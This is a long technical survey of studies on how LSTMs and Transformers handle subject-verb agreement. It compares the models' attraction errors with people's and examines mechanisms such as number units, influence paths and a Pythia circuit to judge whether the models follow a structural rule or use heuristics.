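| In "the boy or the girls", the later noun has more influence | yes, but weaker | yes, but weaker |
| "The gang on the motorcycles" takes a plural verb more often than "the gang near the motorcycles" | no | no |
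| An attractor misleads more in "who sat near the girls" than in "who sat the girls" | no | yes |
| A noun outside the relative clause interferes inside it | yes | no |
| Attractors affect the reading of wrong verbs more than of correct ones | yes | no |

The third row is the most direct test of structure against word order. The LSTMs behaved like model A, with estimated effects of 0.79 for the last noun and 0.29 for the structurally closer one. GPT-2 behaved more like model B, with effects of 0.10 for the last noun and 0.41 for the structurally closer one. Arehalli and Linzen can't say why the results differ, because GPT-2 differs from the LSTMs in design, size and training text.

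GPT-2 was also much more accurate. On Bock and Cutting's sentences, its error rate was between 1.2% and 7.7%, while people's stayed below 15% and the LSTMs' was often above 50% when there was an attractor. But GPT-2 did not match people on every effect, and it did worse than the LSTMs on the last two. The effect of the noun outside the relative clause was not significant overall for GPT-2, but it was significant for singular subjects, where people show it most strongly.

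Extra training on syntax did not make the LSTMs' structural errors more like people's. A second set of LSTMs, trained much like Marvin and Linzen's multi-task network, still showed the reversed effect in the third row and no difference between prepositional phrases and relative clauses. Whether those two differed depended on the training text. LSTMs trained only on the Wall Street Journal made more errors with relative clauses than with prepositional phrases, while those trained only on Wikipedia showed no difference.

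The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Arehalli and Linzen infer that some of the LSTMs' errors arise when the network scores the verb, because a mistake made earlier, in storing the subject's number, should affect correct and wrong verbs equally. But surprisal is a logarithm, and that alone can produce the asymmetry. Suppose an attractor lowers the probability of the correct verb from 0.95 to 0.80 and raises that of the wrong verb from 0.05 to 0.20. The surprisal of the correct verb then rises by only 0.25 bits, while that of the wrong verb falls by 2 bits. A mistake in storing the subject's number could cause both changes. (This calculation is original, as are the imaginary models above.)

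### Larger models and more training text

A more accurate model might also make errors that are more like people's. *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers* (Wilson, Zhou and Frank, 2023) tested this on 32 versions of T5, a Transformer that turns one text into another. Nineteen differed in size and layout, with 16 to 364 million parameters. The other 13 were the same size but were trained on different kinds and amounts of text, from one million to one billion words.

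The models had to change sentences from the past tense to the present, for example from "the professor liked the dean" to "the professor likes the dean". The past-tense verb has the same form whether the subject is singular or plural. The researchers trained the models on 1,098 Wikipedia sentences with no noun between subject and verb, so the training data fit the structural rule and the nearest-noun heuristic equally well. The test sentences had up to two nouns between subject and verb.

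Larger models made fewer errors on most sentence types, and more training text generally helped too. But among models that had learned from simple English, such as speech to children, more text increased the errors on singular subjects when the last noun was plural. The comparison with people gave these results:

- Most models made more errors with singular subjects and plural attractors than with the reverse, as people do.
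- Only two of the 32 made significantly more errors with prepositional phrases than with relative clauses. Four showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.
- All 32 made more errors when the attractor was the last noun than when it was the structurally closer one, and the difference was significant for 30 of them.

The last result may be flawed because the test sentences can be read in more than one way. In "the student near the deans behind the professor liked the president", for example, "behind the professor" could describe the student, which would make "professor" as close to the subject as "deans" is. Franck and colleagues had chosen their words to rule out such readings. Wilson and colleagues report essentially the same result from preliminary tests on Franck and colleagues' original sentences, but they did not check it for statistical significance.

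The match on the first result may also have a cause unrelated to human processing. T5 sometimes splits "likes" into "like" and "s", and the researchers' method then made the model produce "like" first and choose between "s" and the start of a new word. The researchers suspect this could have hidden errors on plural subjects. The models may instead choose the plural form, which has no ending, whenever the evidence conflicts. In either case, the errors would fall mainly on singular subjects, as they do in people.

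Wilson and colleagues also describe a 2020 paper by Arehalli and Linzen, whose LSTMs made more errors with prepositional phrases than with relative clauses. The 2024 study did not find this difference, even in LSTMs that, like the earlier ones, were trained only on Wikipedia. The effect is small in people and appears in some networks but not in similar ones, so it is weak evidence about whether a model uses structure.

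### Eleven Transformers and human reading times

Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested whether such results hold across Transformers. They compared eleven models of up to 4 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Bloom, XGLM and Gemma 3, against the reading times that Wagers and colleagues had measured. For each of two constructions, they varied whether the subject was singular or plural, whether the other noun (the attractor) was singular or plural, and whether the verb was correct. In each construction, people showed a clear effect in only one case, when a plural attractor made an incorrect plural verb easier to read after a singular subject.

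In the first construction, as in "the slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were", all eleven models showed this effect. The plural attractor lowered the surprisal of "were" by 2.4 bits on average, making the wrong verb about five times as probable. Based on the published averages, the correct verb was still about 30 times as probable as "were" after "the slogan on the posters", compared with about 150 times after "the slogan on the poster". An accuracy score would usually count both items as correct and miss the attraction. Nine models also showed a small effect after plural subjects that people did not show.

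The second construction was the relative clause, as in the ungrammatical "the marines who the officer want to promote". The subject of "want" is "officer", which is also the nearest noun, so a pure nearest-noun heuristic predicts no effect of "marines". Most of the models did show an effect, but they differed from each other in the remaining cases, and none matched the whole human pattern. Ten of the eleven had less difficulty with the correct verb "want" after "the marine who the officers" than after "the marines who the officers". No theory of attraction predicts this, because "marines" matches the verb in number and should help if it has any effect. Von der Malsburg and Padó conclude that current Transformers do not explain how people process agreement.

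The models' average results allow a milder interpretation of the relative-clause findings. After plural subjects, changing "marines" to "marine" lowered the surprisal of both the correct and the wrong verb by about 0.8 bits. The ratio of the two verbs' probabilities therefore hardly changed, and minimal-pair scoring would show almost no attraction. After singular subjects, the plural "marines" lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by about 0.9 bits and barely affected the correct one. The models' average preference between verb forms is thus fairly close to the human pattern, but the average still fails to predict reading times and hides large differences between individual models.

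### Singular as the default

Besides attractors, a default number can make a model's errors lopsided. The model predicts that number, singular or plural, unless something in the sentence indicates the other. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found such a default in the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on English Wikipedia.

They used a method that splits the network's activity into the part that comes from a chosen source and the part that comes from everything else. One can then ask which verb form the network would prefer on the basis of the chosen part alone. One of the sources they chose was the subject. Another was the network's intercepts, which are constants that it adds at every step whatever the words are. The accuracies were as follows:

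| Words before the verb | Full network | Subject only | Intercepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% |

With the intercepts alone, the network chose the singular at least 93% of the time. The plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text as the singular ones, so frequency alone does not explain this default, though it did explain some of BERT's preferences. The main analysis and an earlier version both pointed to a singular default, but its strength depended on how each divided credit between sources. With the intercepts removed, accuracy on simple sentences with singular subjects was 69.7% in the main analysis but 7.7% in the earlier version.

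A default can look like rule-following because it gives the right answer on half of a balanced test. In the first row, the intercepts reach 99.8% without any information about the subject's number. A high score on singular subjects is therefore no evidence that a model has found the subject, and the second row shows that this holds even with a plural attractor.

A network with a singular default may still be following the structural rule, though. "Choose the plural if the subject is plural, and otherwise the singular" gives the same answers as that rule. "Plural if any noun is plural" also has a singular default, but it would score 0% in the second row, where the full network scored 87.2%. The 100% scores for plural subjects in the "subject only" column also suggest that the network's plural verbs depend on the subject.

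Some theories of human errors rely on a similar asymmetry. Linzen and Leonard explain that in these theories, only plural nouns carry a number feature that can spread to the subject, so singular attractors cause fewer errors. They suggest that a network could develop a similar asymmetry because singular nouns are more common. But the T5 models may have produced the same pattern of errors with a plural default, so we can't infer a model's default from the pattern.

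### The order in which heuristics appear

A model's errors also change during training. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* followed small language models from the PolyPythia collection, which have between 14 and 410 million parameters. Each size comes in ten versions that started from different random settings. The study measured accuracy at checkpoints saved throughout training, separately for every combination of subject and attractor number, in sentences such as "the athletes near the bike know".

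With "is" and "are", the models went through three phases. At first they almost always preferred "is", the more frequent form. Between about steps 128 and 512, they began to choose the form that matched the noun just before the verb. Accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects with no attractor or with a second plural noun, and fell sharply for singular subjects with a plural attractor. After that, accuracy improved on all combinations of singular and plural nouns. With other verbs, the models went through the same phases with singular and plural swapped, starting with a preference for the plural, the more frequent form of those verbs.

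For "is" and "are", the first two phases resemble "always singular" and the nearest-noun heuristic, which both score 50% on a balanced set of sentences with two nouns. A model that switched completely from one to the other would change half of its answers but keep the same average. The measured averages likewise hardly improved before steps 256 to 512, and in some cases fell, while accuracy on individual combinations of singular and plural nouns was already changing fast. Accuracy on singular subjects with a plural attractor is especially misleading on its own. It starts high because the model chooses the singular verb regardless of the sentence, and the later drop is a sign that the model has begun to use the nouns.

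One possible explanation is that the models learn to use progressively longer stretches of text, starting with how common each word is, then which words follow which, and then longer sequences. In support of this, the effect of the preceding noun appeared later for verbs that a model represents as two tokens, such as "admires". For these verbs, the model has to look back two tokens from the second one to reach the noun. It is unclear whether the models were counting sequences or had a more general ability to use longer contexts.

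The study is exploratory, and its attractors all appear in prepositional phrases after the subject. Because the subject is always the first noun, the improvement in the last phase could come from the first-noun heuristic or from the structural rule.

### Errors and knowledge of the rule

People know the agreement rule and still make attraction errors, so a model's errors do not prove that it lacks the rule. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Linzen and Leonard gave people unlimited time, which reduced their attraction errors but did not eliminate them.

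Arehalli and Linzen connect this distinction to scoring. Their method treats probabilities as rates of choice, so a model that gives the correct verb 80% of the probability has an error rate of 20%, although it makes no error under the usual comparison. They describe the two methods as ends of a range. If one draws n answers from the model and keeps the more frequent one, n = 1 gives their method and a very large n gives the usual comparison. With n = 5, the error rate in this example would be about 6%. Comparing error rates between models and people is therefore meaningful only if the scoring suits the human task.

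The objection is strongest for a model like GPT-2, whose error rates on Bock and Cutting's sentences were no higher than people's. It makes errors in different circumstances than people do, but a model could apply the structural rule and still have different weaknesses. The objection is much weaker for the LSTMs that chose the wrong verb more than half the time when an attractor was present. Occasional slips can't explain such a rate, so there is little reason to think those models were applying the rule in those sentences.

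Human-like errors do not prove human-like processing either. Von der Malsburg and Padó point out that people's agreement errors also appear in the text that language models learn from, so a model may simply have learned to reproduce them. Retraining a model on the same text with those errors removed would test this. If the model still made attraction errors, they would have to come from how it processes sentences.

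## Where rules and richer heuristics still agree

The combined heuristic described earlier switches between the first and the nearest noun at words such as "that" or "near". It gives the same verb as the structural rule throughout Marvin and Linzen's suite. Text consists mostly of short, familiar constructions, so a model could learn many such patterns from it.

Researchers have two main ways to separate a heuristic of this kind from a rule. They can nest clauses more deeply than any stored pattern covers, or look inside a model to see how the subject's number reaches the verb.

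### Three nouns and three verbs

In a centre-embedded sentence, one clause sits in the middle of another. "The farmer swims" becomes "the farmer that the parents love swims", and a second embedding gives "the farmer that the parents that the pilot knows love swims". The verbs pair with the nouns in reverse order, so the pilot knows, the parents love and the farmer swims. A procedure has to store all three nouns and use the most recent one first.

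| Procedure | First verb (pilot) | Second verb (parents) | Third verb (farmer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural rule | knows | love | swims |
| Nearest noun, first noun, majority number, always singular or combined heuristic | knows | loves (wrong) | swims |
| Plural if any noun is plural | know (wrong) | love | swim (wrong) |

Five of the heuristics fail only on the middle verb, whose subject is neither the first noun nor the last. If all eight combinations of singular and plural nouns are equally common, the combined heuristic scores 100% on the first verb, 50% on the second and 100% on the third. (These predictions are original, as are the other calculations in this section that go beyond published figures.)

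The lookup table described earlier would need a separate row for every verb at every depth. Covering sentences with up to D levels takes 1 + 2 + … + D = D(D + 1)/2 rows, or 55 for ten levels. Deeply nested sentences are rare, so ordinary text gives a model little chance to learn the rows for them.

Deeper nesting alone does not rule out every shortcut. A model can find a verb's subject by counting back from the verb and skipping one noun for each verb that has already appeared. In "the farmer that the parents that the pilot knows love swims", this picks "pilot" for "knows", skips one noun to pick "parents" for "love", and skips two to pick "farmer" for "swims". The shortcut works at any depth, but it fails when a prepositional phrase adds a noun. In "the farmer that the parents near the pilot love swims", it wrongly picks "pilot" for "love" and "parents" for "swims". A good test of nesting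 should therefore include nouns that have no verb of their own.

### Recurrent networks: longer but not deeper

With natural text, it is hard to know how deeply nested the training sentences were. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, avoided this problem with an artificial language. It has noun-like and verb-like words that are singular or plural, and adjective-like words that have no number. Two rules generate its sentences (S) from noun phrases (NP) and verb phrases (VP):

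S → NP VP, with probability 1 − p₁

S → NP S VP, with probability p₁

The second rule inserts a whole sentence between a noun and its verb, so p₁ controls depth. Another probability, p₂, controls how many adjective-like words come before each noun and verb, which makes sentences longer without making them deeper. The researchers created nine training sets of a million words each and capped sentence length and depth at the 95th percentile. With p₁ = 0.5, about 6% of sentences would have more than four levels and 3% more than five, so the cap is about five levels.

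Six kinds of recurrent network learned to predict the next word and were then tested on sentences with one to ten levels of nesting and up to 32 adjective-like words between one noun or verb and the next. All six handled distances longer than any in training, mainly in sentences with a single subject and verb. None reliably handled nesting deeper than in training. Two of the six had a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which is the order nested verbs require. The better of these, the stack-LSTM, was almost perfect within the limits of its training sentences but also failed to generalize to deeper nesting.

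The LSTMs did best on the innermost verbs, and the one trained on the longest and deepest sentences also did well on the outermost verb. They did poorly on the verbs in between. The two stack networks and the ordered-neurons LSTM showed the same pattern, which resembles the combined heuristic's predictions. It also makes average accuracy misleading. A model that is always right on the first and last of d verbs and guesses the rest will average

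(2 + (d − 2)/2) / d = 1/2 + 1/d

The average is 83% with three verbs, 70% with five and 60% with ten. It falls steadily even though the model does the same thing at every depth.

Every noun in this language has exactly one verb, so the counting shortcut would solve every test sentence. Success at greater depths would not have shown whether the networks had learned that shortcut or a structural rule, but they failed, which is evidence against both.

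Inside one LSTM, Lakretz and colleagues found a single unit that held the grammatical number of three nested nouns at once. Each noun changed the unit's activity on a different scale, much as each digit after a decimal point stands for a smaller amount. They suggest that such a code could work as a stack, though its capacity would be limited because each additional noun needs finer precision. A pure digit code would lose the oldest noun first, but this network did well on the outermost verb even in sentences more deeply nested than any in its training data, so the code can be only part of the explanation.

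### People, Transformers and unequal tests

People also have trouble with the middle of a nested sentence. Gibson and Thomas (1999), whom Lakretz and colleagues cite, found that people tend to accept a doubly nested sentence with a missing verb only if the missing verb is the middle one. "The farmer that the parents that the pilot knows swims" lacks a verb for "the parents", but readers can easily overlook this.

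Lakretz and co-authors extended the comparison to Transformers in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2022). They tested four models on sentences with one clause inside another. When the inner verb came right after its subject, as in "the keys that the man holds are", the models' accuracy on that verb was nearly perfect. When a three-word phrase separated the two, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", accuracy fell below chance. People in an earlier experiment also found the inner verb difficult, but less so than the models did. The researchers concluded that Transformers fall short at recursive processing.

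Lampinen (2022) replied in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* that the comparison between people and models was unequal. The people had received instructions and training before the test, while the models had no preparation. When Lampinen gave large language models a short prompt, with much less material than the people's training, the models did better than the people and handled deeper nesting than the people had faced. His reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may not have been above chance on the hardest sentences at the start.

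This reply undermines the claim that people can do something that Transformers can't. It is weaker evidence about how the models succeed. A prompt may help a model apply a rule it already has, but the example sentences in the prompt may also give it a pattern to imitate. Success on sentences nested more deeply than the examples is better evidence of a rule, provided that a shortcut such as counting back would fail on them.

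When a model fails on deeply nested sentences, it has not applied the rule successfully under the test conditions. As with attraction errors, this does not show that the model lacks the rule, because people fail on these sentences too. Applying the rule requires memory for every unfinished clause, and any real system has limited memory.

The pattern of errors can still help distinguish a missing rule from limited memory. A lookup table should fail abruptly on cases beyond those covered in training. A rule with limited memory should get worse gradually, and should recover when the task becomes easier in other ways. The recurrent networks handle longer sentences but not more deeply nested ones, which looks more like a lookup table. But deeper nesting also adds nouns to remember, while the adjective-like words used to lengthen sentences add only distance, so a memory limit remains possible.

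### Two kinds of number unit

Evidence from inside a model can sometimes show which noun supplied the verb's number. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* examined the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, which has 1,300 units in two layers. The researchers switched off one unit at a time by fixing its activity at zero. Only two units consistently brought accuracy down to around chance when another noun conflicted with the subject:

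| Words before the verb | Complete network | Without the "singular" unit | Without the "plural" unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | 100% | little change | little change |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | 54.2% | little change |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | little change | 48.0% |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | little change | 78.3% |

"Little change" means a drop of less than 10%. Both units store the subject's number and protect it from later nouns. An LSTM unit updates its stored value at each word by the formula

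new value = f × old value + i × candidate value

where f and i are gates between 0 and 1. After the subject, f stays close to 1 and i close to 0, so the old value survives until the verb.

Ten other, short-range units tracked the number of the most recent noun, switching their activity when a noun of the opposite number appeared. The network therefore contained something like the nearest-noun heuristic alongside a longer-lasting memory of the subject's number. The two long-range units almost always indicated the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb. The researchers suggest that interference from the short-range units might cause such errors and, if so, a network can answer wrongly even when it has correctly stored the subject's number.

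The researchers also found a unit that seemed to track the clause. Its activity rose between the main subject and its verb and dropped right after that verb. In sentences with a relative clause, it stayed active past the inner verb. Its connections to the two long-range units were exceptionally strong, and they pushed the forget gate f towards 1 and the input gate i towards 0. This unit appears to control how long the network keeps information about the subject.

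That is more than the first-noun heuristic requires, because copying the first noun's number doesn't require tracking when the main clause has received its verb. The researchers conclude that LSTMs process syntax "to some extent". However, a heuristic that used "that" as a cue for an extra verb might produce similar activity, and the main subject was the first noun in all of their constructed sentence types. The evidence that the clause-tracking unit matters is also less direct. Removing a group of syntax-related units lowered accuracy on most sentences with an intervening noun, but removing this unit alone did not have the dramatic effect of removing a long-range unit.

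### Influence alone is ambiguous

Changing "the boy near the cars" to "the boys near the cars" should change the verb. If the model's preference changes too, the subject's number has influenced the verb, but the first-noun heuristic would produce the same change. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that influence shows that a model takes account of agreement in some way, but not whether a statistical heuristic or a general rule is responsible.

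They tried to resolve the ambiguity by tracing the routes through which the influence travels. They studied the same LSTM and measured the score of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. By the chain rule of calculus, the subject's effect on this difference is a sum over all routes through the network:

influence = Σ over routes (product of the derivatives along the route)

In sentences such as "the boy near the car greets", the subject's number can travel through the model along 6,946 routes. One of them carried 10% of the positive influence for singular subjects and 5% for plural ones. The same kind of route ranked first in every sentence type tested. An attractor's number travelled along an equivalent route, with a smaller effect in the opposite direction.

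To see how much these routes matter, they replaced parts of the network's activity with average values:

| Network | Across a prepositional phrase | The same with an adverb before the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87% | 96% |
| Without the other noun's main route | 93% | 99% |
| Without the subject's main route | 51% | 55% |
| With only the subject's main route | 70% | 69% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the network has general knowledge of agreement and makes errors when other nouns outweigh the subject. Their results show that one route is important in several contexts. But the test sentences were short and the subject always came first, so a network that copied the first noun's number could also have used the same route every time. Lu and colleagues expect the main route to matter less in longer sentences, where the network may behave more like a heuristic.

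Lu and colleagues also dispute that the two long-range units matter only at long range. In their analysis, both units are influential even when the verb directly follows the subject, whether the subject is singular or plural. The disagreement may come partly from the methods. Switching off a unit shows whether the network can do without it, whereas influence shows whether the network normally uses it. In an easy sentence, the short-range units may compensate for the loss. Lu and colleagues also point out that zero activity may not be neutral between singular and plural.

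### One mechanism or several in Transformers

A model that stores a separate pattern for each construction might use different parts of itself for different constructions. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) looked for such differences in GPT-2 and two other Transformers. They set one neuron at a time to the activity it would have had if the subject were switched from singular to plural, or the reverse, and measured how much the ratio between the two verb forms' probabilities changed.

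In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the neurons' effect followed two patterns, depending on whether anything came between subject and verb. When the verb directly followed its subject, as in simple sentences and inside object relative clauses, the effect grew from layer to layer. When anything separated the two, even a single adverb, the effect peaked in the upper-middle layers and then fell to zero. XLNet, which trains on many word orders, had a single pattern.

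Finlayson and colleagues interpret the two patterns as two mechanisms. An adverb, a prepositional phrase and a relative clause all produced the same pattern, so the division does not match a table with one row per construction. A model like GPT-2 predicts each word at the position of the word before it. If the verb directly follows the subject, the subject's number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb, but if an adverb comes between them, the model has to carry the number forward. The second pattern could therefore come from the same procedure for choosing the noun, with an extra step.

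They also compared which neurons mattered most in each construction. In GPT-2, similar constructions tended to share more of these neurons. In Transformer-XL, sharing depended more on the number of the intervening noun than on the type of phrase it was in, so it need not follow syntactic structure. For example, a relative clause with a singular noun shared more neurons with a prepositional phrase than with a relative clause containing a plural noun.

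A more direct test is to find a mechanism using one construction and then try it on others. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* did this with Pythia-1b, a Transformer with about a billion parameters. Using phrases such as "the key to the cabinet", it identified a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that moves information from one word's position to another's. Ten of the neurons respond to the subject's number, the head carries that information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons affect which verb form the model chooses.

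They measured the circuit's importance with the "agreement gap" G, the average of log(P(correct verb) / P(wrong verb)). Let G₀ be the normal gap, G_avg the gap when average values replace the circuit's activity, and G_swap the gap when the circuit's activity comes from the same sentence with the opposite subject number. If G_opp is the gap for that opposite sentence, scored with the original verb forms, then

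necessity = (G₀ − G_avg) / G₀

sufficiency = (G₀ − G_swap) / (G₀ − G_opp)

For prepositional phrases, replacing the activity with averages reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so necessity is 78%. Swapping it changed the gap to −2.29, compared with −3.48 for the opposite sentence, so sufficiency is 83%. The circuit also worked on sentences that had played no part in its discovery:

| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
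|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| No intervening phrase | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

This is good evidence that the model uses at least some of the same mechanisms for these constructions. But the subject is the first noun in all four constructed types, so the circuit could implement either a structural rule or the first-noun heuristic. The researchers also tried variations, including one where another noun comes before the subject ("at the office, the guard near the doctors"), and report that the circuit held up under most of them.

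The circuit failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "the guard near the doctors often", even though adverbs don't affect agreement under the grammatical rule. The model may use other components in these cases, since the researchers don't claim that their circuit is complete.

The same study shows that a correct answer is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it. Early in training, after 2,000 steps, Pythia-1b got 99.0% of the minimal pairs right, mainly using two attention heads other than the one in the final circuit. By the end of training it relied mainly on the head in the final circuit, and its accuracy was similar, at 94.8%. The model may have chosen the noun by the same procedure throughout, but researchers could not have detected the change in heads from the scores alone.

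### Why reuse is not proof of a rule

Components may also serve several kinds of agreement. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* examined seven openly available models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of the 67 sets in *BLiMP*, the researchers selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then compared these units across sets.

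On average, two subject–verb agreement sets shared 40% of their selected units. A subject–verb set shared 23% with sets for other kinds of agreement, such as that between "these" and "books", but only 7% with sets for unrelated rules. The overlap expected by chance was 1%. As a control, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences, changing the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to these changes had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, so some of the sharing may have little to do with syntax.

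Removing the selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for randomly chosen units. Across models, the average drop ranged from less than one point to 21. The researchers describe their analyses as primarily correlational.

Reuse of the same model components across constructions favours a general rule, because a single rule would be expected to use the same components in many sentences, while a collection of separate patterns could easily use different ones. If someone thinks reuse has a probability of 90% under a general rule and 45% under a collection of patterns, observing it should double their odds in favour of the rule.

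It is not proof, because a collection of patterns could share components too. Choosing a verb form involves several steps, and most of them are the same for a rule and a heuristic:

| Step | Differs between rule and heuristic? | Evidence from inside models |
|---|---|---|
| Register whether nouns are singular or plural | no | ten neurons at the subject in Pythia-1b |
| Select the noun that controls the verb | yes | clause-tracking unit in the LSTM |
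| Carry that noun's number to the verb | no | long-range units in the LSTM, attention head in Pythia-1b |
| Favour the matching verb form | no | eight neurons at the point of prediction in Pythia-1b |

A model that used a lookup table only to choose which noun the verb agrees with could still use one set of components to recognise plural nouns and another to produce plural verbs. Agreement between "these" and "books" also requires the model to represent number, but not to find a subject. Units that contribute to both kinds of agreement may therefore play no part in finding the subject.

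The Pythia circuit shows which head carries the subject's number, but not what makes that head attend to the subject. One could learn more by testing the circuit on sentences where the structural rule and the combined heuristic select different nouns, such as "the bankers near the park knew the officer smiles". One could change the number of "bankers" and "officer" separately and measure which change affects the verb through that head. This would show which noun the model had selected.
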